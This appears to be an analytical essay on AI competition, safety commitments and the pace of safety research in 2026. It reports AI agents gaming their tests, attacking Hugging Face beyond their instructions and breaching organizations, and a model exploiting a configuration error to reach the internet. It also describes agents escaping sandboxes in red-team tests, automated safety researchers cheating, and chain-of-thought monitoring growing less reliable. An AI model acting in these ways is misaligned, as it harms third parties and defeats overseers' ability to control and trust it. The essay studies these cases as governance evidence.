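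Anthropic went further in February 2026, when version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy left out an earlier commitment to pause training. The original policy, published in September 2023, tied each level of dangerous capability to a set of safeguards called an AI Safety Level (ASL). If Anthropic couldn't meet the required level in time, it would "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" (quoted in PC Gamer). *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, describes this as a commitment to pause both development and deployment.

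In the new policy, Anthropic calls the change "driven by a collective action problem", because the overall risk depends on what many developers do. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a critical newsletter article, reports that Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons in the post that announced the policy. Tests had turned out to be ambiguous, so the company often couldn't tell whether a model had passed a threshold. Governments had been slow to act on safety and had turned their attention to competitiveness. Some of the strongest safeguards might also be impossible for one company to achieve. For example, the research organization RAND describes a security standard meant to stop the most capable state hackers, and says that meeting it is "currently not possible".

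That last reason depends partly on rivalry. Under the old pledge, Anthropic had to wait if it couldn't yet build a required safeguard. A developer with no rivals could wait without losing customers, although it would still lose the profit from the models it didn't build. Competition therefore helps explain why Anthropic changed the pledge before having to keep it.

The new policy lists the precautions that Anthropic plans to take regardless of what other companies do, and separately lists those it thinks the whole industry should take. The precautions found only on the second list are roughly those that Anthropic says it would take only if its rivals did the same, although some would also need help from governments. Anthropic must now publish safety goals, grade its own progress toward them, and publish reports on its models' risks every three to six months. Outside experts must review some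 of these reports. Anthropic now discloses more about its safety practices but makes fewer binding promises about them.

Companies also loosen safety commitments without citing competition. In 2023 Anthropic committed to define ASL-4 by the time one of its models reached ASL-3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 in May 2025, it had thresholds for ASL-4 but not the detailed warning-sign tests it had promised. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and said that the levels now worked differently. Competition may still have played a part, but promises can also become inconvenient for ordinary reasons, and blaming rivals is an easier way to explain the change in public.

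### Less time for testing

In April 2025, several reports, including one in the Financial Times, claimed that OpenAI had cut the time it spent on safety testing. According to The Decoder's summary of the reports, the company had significantly shortened its reviews since GPT-4.

OpenAI gave an innocent explanation in its policy from the same month. It wrote that it could now improve models more often, sometimes without a long training run, and needed tests that could keep up. It therefore relies on automated tests before every major release. It can add slower "deep dives" when it needs more evidence, such as laboratory studies or attempts by outside experts to misuse the model. Automation might mean that a test that took a team a month in 2023 now takes a day.

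Shorter testing is therefore not proof of worse testing. It is also not proof that competition is the cause, because a company without rivals might shorten its tests too if it had automated them. The worry is that a company in a hurry will skip slow tests it would otherwise have run. To tell whether this has happened, outsiders would need to know how long each model was tested and which tests the company left out. OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its tests and its reasons for releasing a model, but not how many days it spends testing.

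The pace of releases is a problem for tests that can't be automated. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial of whether its models help people do dangerous biology, and found that more powerful models become available before such studies finish. According to the technology blog Tech Trenches, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22, 2026, and two more models 48 days later, on November 9. A four-month trial that started with the September release would still have had more than two months to run by then. Anthropic also told investors that new models might develop too fast for it to evaluate and safeguard them, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

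Rivalry is one reason for this pace. In a draft share prospectus, Anthropic called a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases "inherent to remaining at the frontier" (Wang and Soni, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*, Reuters). But the company also said that new models bring in customers and revenue, which would give even a monopolist a reason to release them.

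### Outside grades and a resignation

Independent ratings seem to provide evidence that doesn't depend on the companies' own accounts. According to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, an outside grade of Anthropic fell to 1.7 in October 2025, after an earlier cut. The company dropped its pause pledge four months later, so that decision can't explain the lower grade.

The meaning of a safety grade depends on how the rater assigns it. If the rater scores published policies, a company could halve its testing time without losing points, yet lose several for admitting that it won't keep a promise. A grade can also fall because the rater expects more as models become more dangerous. Grades can't isolate the effect of competition, because that would require comparing the same company with and without rivals.

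Employees know more than outsiders about what happens inside AI companies, and a few have resigned in protest. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, before his stock options vested. He had worked at both Anthropic and OpenAI, most recently on pretraining, the long first stage of building a model. He wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives" (quoted in Kim, *Everyone wants to slow AI down. Nobody wants to lead the way*). His posts drew more than 100 million views.

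Coxon's warning carries some weight because he gave up money to make it and had seen two competing developers from the inside. It is good evidence that he sincerely thought they were racing. But in the words Kim quotes, he judges the companies' overall direction and doesn't name a test that one of them skipped because of the other. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, has put the chance that AI could kill humans within a decade at more than 10 percent, according to Wang and Soni. Some people who stay at AI companies are therefore alarmed too, and a resignation also reflects what a person thinks he can achieve by staying.

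### How a race to the top works

Competition can also raise standards. Anthropic has long said that it wants to start a "race to the top", and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) gives the fullest account of how it expects this to work. Amodei uses the phrase to mean showing that a responsible practice is possible and then using "market-like forces" to get other companies to adopt it, not building safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI.

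Safety practices spread between AI companies partly through copying, because rivals can use a published safety method without paying for the research. They also spread through competition for staff. Amodei says that many people joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says that once a few candidates have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He sees a similar effect, less often, with customers and the press.

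In the payoff tables, copying safety practices reduces what a company loses by taking care, while recruits, customers and good publicity increase what it gains. Racing scored one point more than care in the prisoner's dilemma, so care would score higher there if these benefits were together worth more than one point.

There is good evidence that AI companies have copied one another's safety practices. According to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted policies broadly similar to its 2023 policy within a few months, and some companies later added filters against bioweapons requests like its own. Anthropic has an interest in claiming credit, but OpenAI confirms part of this account, saying in a footnote to its own framework that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's updated policy. In another footnote, OpenAI says that Meta's framework helped it decide which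 dangers to track.

The claim about recruits rests mainly on Amodei's word. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read blog on AI, likes the idea but suspects it can mislead. He points out in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that candidates who want to look like a good fit for Anthropic may praise a practice they hardly care about, and its rivals may then overestimate how much recruits value it. He still thinks the effects are usually good.

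Investors don't seem to have applied much of this pressure. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* notes that Anthropic's value rose by more than $900 billion after the October 2025 grade, even though the low score was public. The company dropped its pause pledge in the same month it raised $30 billion. But its sales were growing so quickly that investors could have disliked both the grade and the decision to drop the pledge and still bought shares.

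A race to the top also favors precautions that outsiders can see. A job candidate can read a published policy, but she can't tell whether a company gave its last model three weeks of testing or three days. Outsiders also can't verify Anthropic's delay of a training run in November 2026 because, as Tech Trenches observes, nobody outside the company knew the original date. Weak practices can spread the same way as good ones. If the developer best known for caution gives up its promise to pause, a rival's recruits have less reason to ask for a similar promise.

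Amodei admits that the race to the top works better for a company in the lead, because it has more power to raise the others' standards, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". Anthropic must build very capable models to have this influence, and each one gives its competitors something to catch up with. Amodei thinks Anthropic's record justifies the approach overall, and says the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission.

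Mowshowitz disagrees because he considers Anthropic's idea of the top "still woefully inadequate". Suppose keeping a superintelligence under control required precautions at level 9 out of 10. Lifting every company from 3 to 5 would be a real improvement for today's models but would not be enough to control a superintelligence, which the companies would build sooner because they had been racing. Mowshowitz adds that a company can set an example from second place. Amodei accepts this in a footnote but thinks the effect is weaker from there.

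Amodei's reply depends on his belief that careful developers can make the risks very small. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to think nobody could build AI safely. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts his belief without arguing for it. The two men disagree about how much care a superintelligence would need. Evidence that companies copy one another can't settle that, since both men mostly agree that companies do.

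### Models that companies held back

Anthropic held back Mythos, a model unusually good at finding flaws in software, when a company caught in a tight competitive trap would have released it as soon as it could sell it. In June 2026, Anthropic still had not released Mythos widely and was using it with partners to find and fix security holes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO*. In a post quoted by Tech Trenches, Amodei later wrote that Anthropic had held the model back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

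This fits the two-team race model, in which the leader can take as much care as its lead allows. Anthropic was ahead when it chose caution, so the case is little evidence of what it would do when behind. The delay also hurt its sales more than its research, since its own staff were already using Mythos Preview by March. Restricting access wasn't fully effective. According to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, an unauthorized group used a contractor's access to get into the model on the day Anthropic announced it.

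By September Anthropic was considering a new release to counter OpenAI's momentum after the launch of GPT-6 Astra, according to three people cited in The Straits Times' *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026). Amodei had just published an essay calling on the industry to slow down, and Claude Opus 5.5 came out ten days later. If the three people were right, a rival's launch influenced the timing of Anthropic's. That doesn't show that Anthropic lowered a safeguard, and neither The Straits Times nor Reuters describes a test it skipped to get the model out.

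The following week, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for public release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). Unlike Anthropic with Mythos, OpenAI held back when a rival had just released a strong model. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, judged Opus 5.5 clearly the best model available that autumn, at least until OpenAI released a version 6.2.

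So a company can withhold a model even under pressure. But a model that exceeds its instructions is a poor product, because few businesses want an agent that goes into systems it was told to leave alone. OpenAI was also under scrutiny after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and another incident could have hurt it more than a late release. Alexander's third restraint, the need to please customers, may explain the decision just as well as concern for the public does. A harder test would be whether a company would withhold a model that its customers loved and that endangered only other people.

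Mythos came closer to that test. Anthropic waited about four months, even though many companies would have paid for a tool that finds flaws in software and the people most at risk were those with flawed software.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its first public sale of shares, with the Securities and Exchange Commission on October 26, 2026. In it, the company warned that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and cost it revenue, as quoted by Tech Trenches. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reports the same warning. Anthropic had recently delayed a training run for more than a month, and pauses in training could also leave it behind its competitors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over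 Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*.

A prospectus is a useful source because a company can face legal trouble for false statements in it. Companies also use prospectuses to list nearly everything that might go wrong. The warning is good evidence that Anthropic sees a conflict between safety and speed, but it isn't evidence that the company gave up any particular precaution.

In a confidential draft that Wang and Soni saw a month earlier, Anthropic called safety work "resource-intensive" and said its returns were unclear. It also said it believed "the market will reward" reliable and secure AI. Both can be true, since customers pay for some kinds of safety and not for others.

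Anthropic told investors that it must divide limited funds between safety, staff and computing power. It still has plenty of cash. According to Mowshowitz, it had $112 billion in cash and $19 billion in short-term investments at the end of June, although he puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. Skilled people, chips and time are probably scarcer than money. A researcher who spends a month making a model safer can't spend that month making the next one more capable.

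Mowshowitz also interprets the filing as Anthropic telling investors that it would lose to its rivals unless it achieved recursive self-improvement. Shareholders would then have a reason to want the development that Amodei is asking governments to limit. Their power is limited for now, because a special share gives Anthropic's founders just over half of the votes on ordinary matters. But the founders' control offers no protection against this pressure if they also believe that Anthropic needs recursive self-improvement to compete.

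Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent on the morning Amodei announced the November training delay, according to Tech Trenches. But index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise doesn't show that investors welcomed the delay.

### Lower safety, or slower growth in safety?

Frontier developers take more precautions than they did in early 2023. The largest now have written policies on catastrophic risk, some filter requests about bioweapons, and Anthropic publishes regular risk reports. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that in November 2026 the company was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects, about 2 percent of the roughly 5,300 staff it had at the end of September.

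The reports of shorter testing at OpenAI are the main evidence that a developer now does less safety work on each model than it used to, though automation may explain some of the difference. When Anthropic dropped its pledge, it removed a limit on its future actions rather than a safeguard already in use. The company says that it met its ASL-3 standard at reasonable cost and rewrote the policy before reaching the higher levels, where it expected difficulties.

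A smaller share of computing power for safety work is easy to mistake for a cut, but it can also mean that safety work is growing more slowly than other research. Wang and Soni report that, by Anthropic's own figures, safety got about 6 percent of the company's research computing over one sample week in July 2026. One week can't show a trend, but suppose the share had been 10 percent a year earlier and the total had tripled since. Safety work would then have 80 percent more computing power than before (0.06 × 3 = 0.18, compared with 0.10), while everything else would have more than three times as much.

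This evidence suggests that competition has mostly limited the growth of safety, especially where precautions are burdensome, as the race models predict. Companies copied one another's policies and filters, which burdened them relatively little, but Anthropic withdrew the promise that could have stopped it from training its next model.

It is harder to say how much more companies would have done on safety without rivals. A single developer would have had more time, but it could not have copied competitors' safety practices or lost recruits to a more careful company, and it might have had less reason to publish anything. Anthropic's list of what the whole industry should do is the closest a developer has come to an answer, but Anthropic wrote it knowing that it would not have to follow the list alone.

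Safety measures that improve more slowly than the danger grows may leave the public no better off than measures that get worse. A filter that was adequate for a chatbot in 2023 may do little to stop an agent that can break into other companies' computers. If a developer's precautions become twice as effective while its models become four times as dangerous, the remaining risk doubles.

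## Whether safety research can keep pace with capabilities

Safety keeps pace with capabilities if, at each level of capability, the required safeguards have passed their tests and are in use before anyone uses the model, including the developer's own staff. Staff are included because a model can do damage before its release. For example, a developer has fallen behind if it is already running a model whose safeguards won't be ready until next spring.

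### How safety can improve and still fall behind

Suppose the best model in the first year needs 10 safeguards, and the number needed doubles every year. Safety teams start with 8 working safeguards and increase that number by 50% each year.

| Year | Safeguards needed | Safeguards working | Share in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 8 | 80% |
| 2 | 20 | 12 | 60% |
| 3 | 40 | 18 | 45% |
| 4 | 80 | 27 | 34% |

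By the fourth year, the teams have more than tripled their number of working safeguards, but the number of missing safeguards has risen from 2 to 53.

If developers stop improving capabilities in the second year and safety teams continue at the same rate, the teams close the gap in about 15 months. If the safety teams stop too, 8 safeguards are still missing however long the pause lasts. A slowdown helps only if the need for safeguards grows more slowly than the number in place. If the need grows by 50 percent a year, as fast as the safeguards do, the share in place stays at 60 percent. If it grows by 30 percent, catching up takes about three and a half years.

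Nobody can count real safeguards like this, and one missing safeguard may matter more than all the others. But the same reasoning explains an exemption in a rule that Anthropic adopted in November 2026. For 14 days after training a new frontier model, the company will not use it to develop more capable models, but may use it immediately for alignment and security work. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that Anthropic itself decides which work qualifies. The distinction is often unclear. For example, a method that helps a model detect its own mistakes makes it both safer and more capable.

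### Is the gap growing?

Developers can't choose the right safeguards without knowing what a model can do, and by 2026 many of the tasks METR uses to measure this had become too easy for the strongest models. Tests of how models behave are also limited, because they mostly reveal the failures researchers thought to look for.

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organizations during misconfigured security tests, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. In a later assessment of its incidents, Anthropic admitted that its audits before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It has since added tests for this behavior, including a hacking exercise that cannot be solved by attacking only the permitted targets, but it still finds it hard to identify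 a model's worst behavior before release.

In the best-known failure of the year, OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, between July 11 and 13. The agents were being tested on their hacking skills, but nobody had asked them to attack the company. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be working in isolation, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack, and they seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test scored them.

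Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16. OpenAI found on July 20 that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its technical report on the incident. So the isolation failed, and OpenAI took a week after the attack ended to identify its probable source.

The attack hurt no one and did little economic damage. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that a more capable swarm with the same degree of misalignment could have caused a catastrophe. He worries that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He doesn't explain how he arrived at those figures, but his concern doesn't depend on them, because a slightly misaligned model can do more harm as it becomes more capable, even if its alignment gets no worse.

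One incident shows that there is a gap, but not that it is growing. To show that it is, researchers would need to compare how often successive models fail in this way, adjusting for how many agents a company runs and how much freedom it gives them. The closest thing to such a comparison suggests the opposite. Anthropic found that what it calls biased reasoning has become less common in its successive production models, and it tentatively credits changes in training.

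Monitoring gives more reason to worry. In *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist recalls the 2023 results that convinced him the company could scale up reasoning models, which form a chain of thought before they answer. When a model writes out its reasoning, a person or a second model can read it and may spot a plan to cheat, even if nobody designed a test for that kind of cheating. But this works only while the written reasoning reflects what the model is doing.

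Pachocki called for a slowdown partly because he thinks monitoring is becoming less reliable, according to *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits on AI Research* (Abdullahi, 2026). *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* (Constantin, 2026) reports his view that no company should keep scaling at maximum speed. His opinion carries weight because he has seen models that outsiders haven't, but his warning doesn't show how quickly monitoring is getting worse.

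Some of his colleagues and competitors have similar doubts. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates told Axios that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believe their most capable internal models can be safely released. Parekh (2026) summarizes the report in *AI: The Labs ‘Live in the Future’, and Fear It* and says that some of the debate is now about whether to train new models at all. Keeping a model inside the company protects the public from criminals who would misuse it, but it does much less about a model that gets out of control, as the Hugging Face attack showed.

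### How far AI can speed up safety research

AI could also help safety researchers work faster. Anthropic and researchers in its fellowship program published several experiments on this in 2026. In March, *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) described an agent that, with little human help, reduces failures such as political bias and sycophancy (a model's habit of agreeing with users even when they are wrong). In April, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) asked whether AI could give alignment researchers the same boost it was already giving people developing new models.

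The most detailed test came in August, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* by Chen, Wen and Kirchner. They chose ten failures that public benchmarks can measure, including deception, sycophancy, power seeking and vulnerability to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals). For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, wrote it up before seeing any results, and trained a small open model for about 30 minutes. A separate program then scored the trained model, and the agents could see and build on one another's results.

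Chen and colleagues scored each method by how much of the gap it closed between the untrained model's result and a perfect one. If a model starts at 40 percent on a benchmark and training takes it to 70, the method has closed half the gap. They combined the scores from three to five benchmarks for each failure using a geometric mean, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve. They also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

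The best methods closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap, depending on the failure. They also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen and still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. But these were small models. The one used for deception had about 2 billion parameters, so even a model several times larger is tiny by current standards. In two further runs on open models of 32 and 72 billion parameters, the agents reduced all ten failures together.

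For comparison, 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the ten failures. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. On deception, the AI methods closed 85 percent of the gap on average across several runs, compared with an average of 20 percent for six human proposals. This comparison overstates the difference because it sets the AI's best methods against the average human one. The best human proposal was much closer. Anthropic says in its summary of the study that Claude's best method beat it by 20 percent.

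Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the agents could try a method, see its score and improve it, while the people submitted an idea and never got to revise it. This was a serious handicap because an idea that closed 60 percent of the gap on two benchmarks but none of it on a third scored zero, and its author couldn't fix the third. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check on general abilities.

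The AI score was also the best of about 150 attempts, so luck inflated it. If all 150 methods were equally good and each measurement was typically off by 3 points, the highest score would be about 8 points too high. This effect can't explain the improvements on the unseen benchmark, but the comparison with people used the benchmarks the agents had been working on.

The costs are easier to compare. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run and a researcher $150, not counting the chips used for training. Five agents working for the full 48 hours would cost $960, less than the $1,200 for one person's eight-hour day. A safety team could afford to test many more ideas this way. Chen and colleagues suggest having agents run the tests while people choose the benchmarks and refine the best results.

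Anthropic also tried the method on a production model. Claude Sonnet 5 had 60 hours to fix a version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 closed 65 percent of the gap, compared with 72 percent for the released version of Opus 4.8. This is encouraging because a weaker model improved a stronger one, and developers may one day need today's models to help align their successors. But Anthropic didn't check whether the improvement would survive extensive further training on other tasks, which is an important way developers make models more capable.

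Chen and colleagues chose the ten failures because they were all well known and measurable. They contrast this work with harder problems, such as supervising an AI that knows more than its supervisors, where an automated researcher could make a mistake or cheat without anyone noticing. Anthropic found attempted cheating in 39 of about 1,600 records of the agents' work, or 2.4 percent. The company is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8's attempts still tend to show up in its reasoning, but warns that future models' attempts may not. The hope of automating safety research therefore depends partly on the kind of monitoring that Pachocki thinks is getting less reliable.

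Interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, might eventually provide another way to check. Claude used one interpretability technique, activation steering, to treat sycophancy. The technique changes the numbers inside a model as it writes, here to push it away from flattery, and Claude used the resulting answers as cleaner training examples. This shows that researchers can use a model's internals to correct a fault they already know about, but it is little evidence that they can find a hidden aim nobody suspects, which is much harder.

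### Which safety work competition rewards

Some of the ten failures annoy paying customers. A law firm doesn't want a model to make claims its sources don't support. A company that lets an agent read its email doesn't want the agent to obey instructions a stranger has hidden in a message. Competition rewards developers for fixing these problems, as it does for making models follow instructions.

Other failures mainly hurt people who aren't customers. If a jailbroken model helps a criminal, the criminal has no reason to complain, and the developer suffers only if the police, the press or the courts connect the crime to its model. Sycophancy is in between, since users want correct answers but many also enjoy hearing that they are right.

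Safety monitoring takes a lot of computing power and doesn't make the product better. OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20 percent to its computing needs, according to *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026). A developer that added this overhead to all its work and couldn't get more chips would have to do about 17 percent less. A rival without the monitoring could use all its chips for research or customers. OpenAI adopted the monitoring anyway, after the Hugging Face attack showed how much trouble an unmonitored group of agents could cause the company itself. A developer that hasn't had such an incident has less reason to adopt it.

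The study of automated researchers deliberately tested safety improvements that competition is less likely to discourage. Chen and colleagues threw out methods that made models noticeably less capable, and the methods they kept required few resources. The winning fix for Opus 4.8 used just over 2,000 training examples. If AI mostly helps with work of this kind, developers will get better at the safety problems they already had a business reason to solve, while monitoring and security still compete with research for money and chips. Even these fixes could have a downside if developers respond by deploying riskier systems, as some of the race models predict.

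### Safety staff and spending

The available figures on developers' spending on safety compared with capabilities are weak. The best is Anthropic's own estimate that safety work used about 6 percent of its research computing in a sample week in July 2026. The company spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of the year, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks* (2026). If all of that had gone to research, and the July week was typical, safety's share would have been about $540 million. The real figure was probably far lower, because much of the computing served customers.

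What counts as safety also matters. If OpenAI monitored all its computing, the monitoring would take up about 17 percent of the total, nearly three times Anthropic's 6 percent. That wouldn't mean OpenAI did three times as much safety research, since running a monitor is not research.

Staff numbers have similar problems. Mathur reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety projects before it began moving more than 100 additional employees in November. Most of those dozens came from teams that train and run its models, so their transfers both increased safety staff and reduced capabilities staff. If a company had 400 people on safety and 1,600 on capabilities, moving 100 across would change the ratio of safety to capabilities staff from 1:4 to 1:3. But outsiders can't calculate Anthropic's ratio without knowing how many people worked on safety before the transfers. The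 company's total headcount doesn't help, because it includes many people who do neither kind of research.

OpenAI's safety teams became part of its research organization in July 2026, and the head of its Safety Systems team left, according to Expansión's *La directora de ética de OpenAI se va en plena fuga* (2026). The merger could bring safety researchers closer to the people who train the models, or it could leave them less independent. It also makes safety and capabilities headcounts harder to compare, because one person may now work on both a model's coding skills and its honesty.

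Better spending figures would still not show whether safety is keeping pace. A developer could spend half its budget on safety and have no working safeguard against the next model's most dangerous ability, or spend very little because the safeguard was easy to build.

### A year or two, or many years

Amodei thinks that slowing down in 2023 would have achieved little. Models at the time couldn't act coherently on their own or deceive people to a significant degree, so he compares studying their alignment to learning human psychology from bacteria. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". He believes developers could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong if they had an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability and used it to work on alignment.

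The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, thinks many years of slowdown are needed to make the risk very small (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Lifland doesn't think researchers are a year or two from knowing, with high confidence, how to align a superintelligence, even with AI helping them.

Amodei and Lifland partly have different goals in mind. An extra year or two could greatly reduce a risk, say from 20 percent to 5, without making it very small. However, Amodei wrote in his second essay that the right choices can make the risks "very small". Lifland reads him as believing that a slowdown within the United States would probably be enough, though Amodei doesn't say so directly.

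The disagreement is mainly about whether what researchers learn from today's models will still work on a superintelligence. If it will, most of the remaining job is to study the models carefully, fix what goes wrong and keep to high standards. Mowshowitz calls this the "operational excellence theory of alignment". If it won't, researchers still have to make discoveries that nobody can schedule, and carefully fixing current models could give them false confidence.

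If the models of 2023 were too different from today's to teach researchers much, as Amodei's comparison with bacteria suggests, then today's may be too different from a superintelligence. He could answer that the important behaviors have now appeared, since current models deceive, cheat and work together against instructions, which earlier ones could not do in any serious way. But a superintelligence might recognize every test it was given, or have reasoning that no person could follow, and researchers can't fully study those problems until they appear in a model.

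The evidence so far is mixed. Fixes that Claude found on small models worked on larger ones, which supports Amodei, but the larger models were of the same general kind and the failures were already familiar. Anthropic's audits missed serious misalignment in models it had built and knew well. That supports Lifland, although better audits might have caught it without a scientific breakthrough.

How much AI can speed up safety research also depends on what kind of work is left. Suppose that safety researchers have ten years of work left at their current speed, and that AI makes work whose results can be clearly scored ten times as fast but doesn't help with the rest. If nine of the ten years are work of the first kind, the job takes 1.9 years (0.9 + 1). If only five are, it takes 5.5 years (0.5 + 5). Two people who agree about how good AI is at research could therefore still disagree about whether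 two years is enough, because they disagree about what kind of work is left.

Even a year or two of delay would be hard to get. Among other limits, Amodei has proposed a law that would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. Lifland estimates that if the rule started in January 2027 and applied to every small improvement, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. He stresses that these figures are very uncertain.

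A two-year delay would also use up the American lead over China unless Chinese developers slowed down too, either by agreement or because they had less American work to copy. A delay of many years would almost certainly require an agreement, so Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate one with China. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would want American developers to resume, but as slowly as they could without losing.

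Waiting also harms people whom AI might have helped. Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and Amodei expects AI to cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. If he is right about that, and a year or two is enough for safety, as he believes, every further year of delay would lead to many preventable deaths. If Lifland is right about safety, though, ending the delay after two years would mean building a superintelligence that nobody yet knew how to control.

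## What happened when developers tried to slow down in 2026

If AI developers are in a strict trap, like the two in the first payoff table, none will slow down alone, and any that tries will lose ground. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each slowed some of their most advanced work while rivals carried on, which provides a rough test of that prediction.

### From a petition to two pauses

On July 28, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They expected automating AI research to speed up AI development, and wrote that every company and country faced "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing the frontier, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. One copy of the statement lists 1,171 signatories, and Fortune (2026) soon counted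 more than 1,200. The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer.

Signing the statement was easy, so the signatures don't show what any company would give up. But the statement did let people at rival companies see that they shared a worry. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed because it helped establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary. In game theory, a fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Common knowledge can be enough to end a race in an assurance game, but not in a prisoner's dilemma. Leo Gao of OpenAI described something closer to the prisoner's dilemma when he said that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

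Three weeks later, OpenAI announced that it had stopped some of its work because its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Heath reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. According to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, the pause lasted two weeks and applied to reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model's successful attempts) for models OpenAI meant to deploy. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* that it also held back its largest planned training run until August 28. Its researchers moved much of the computing power freed by the August restrictions to other models, and the company began releasing GPT-6 Astra on September 3.

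By September 11, Altman had raised the idea of a voluntary pause with rival developers at a staff meeting, according to Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, who thought the companies might struggle to agree. The next day Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he proposed three steps:

1. Every frontier developer accepts embedded evaluators.
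2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step on its own. Amodei wrote that pacing means companies take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outsiders confirm that they have, but it doesn't mean halting training. If everyone did this, he argued, developers would gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States’ lead in AI". Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and supported giving independent evaluators access, as The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* reports. Elon Musk also expressed support, while President Trump was skeptical, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

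On September 20, OpenAI stopped work again after one of its research models used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. This time the company paused reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models, and resumed both on October 1, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape, move between systems and reach the live internet, and OpenAI fixed them before it resumed training.

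On September 29, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. The Accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. An auditor may help the companies trust one another, but none of these measures limits how fast they train models.

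### Anthropic's delay

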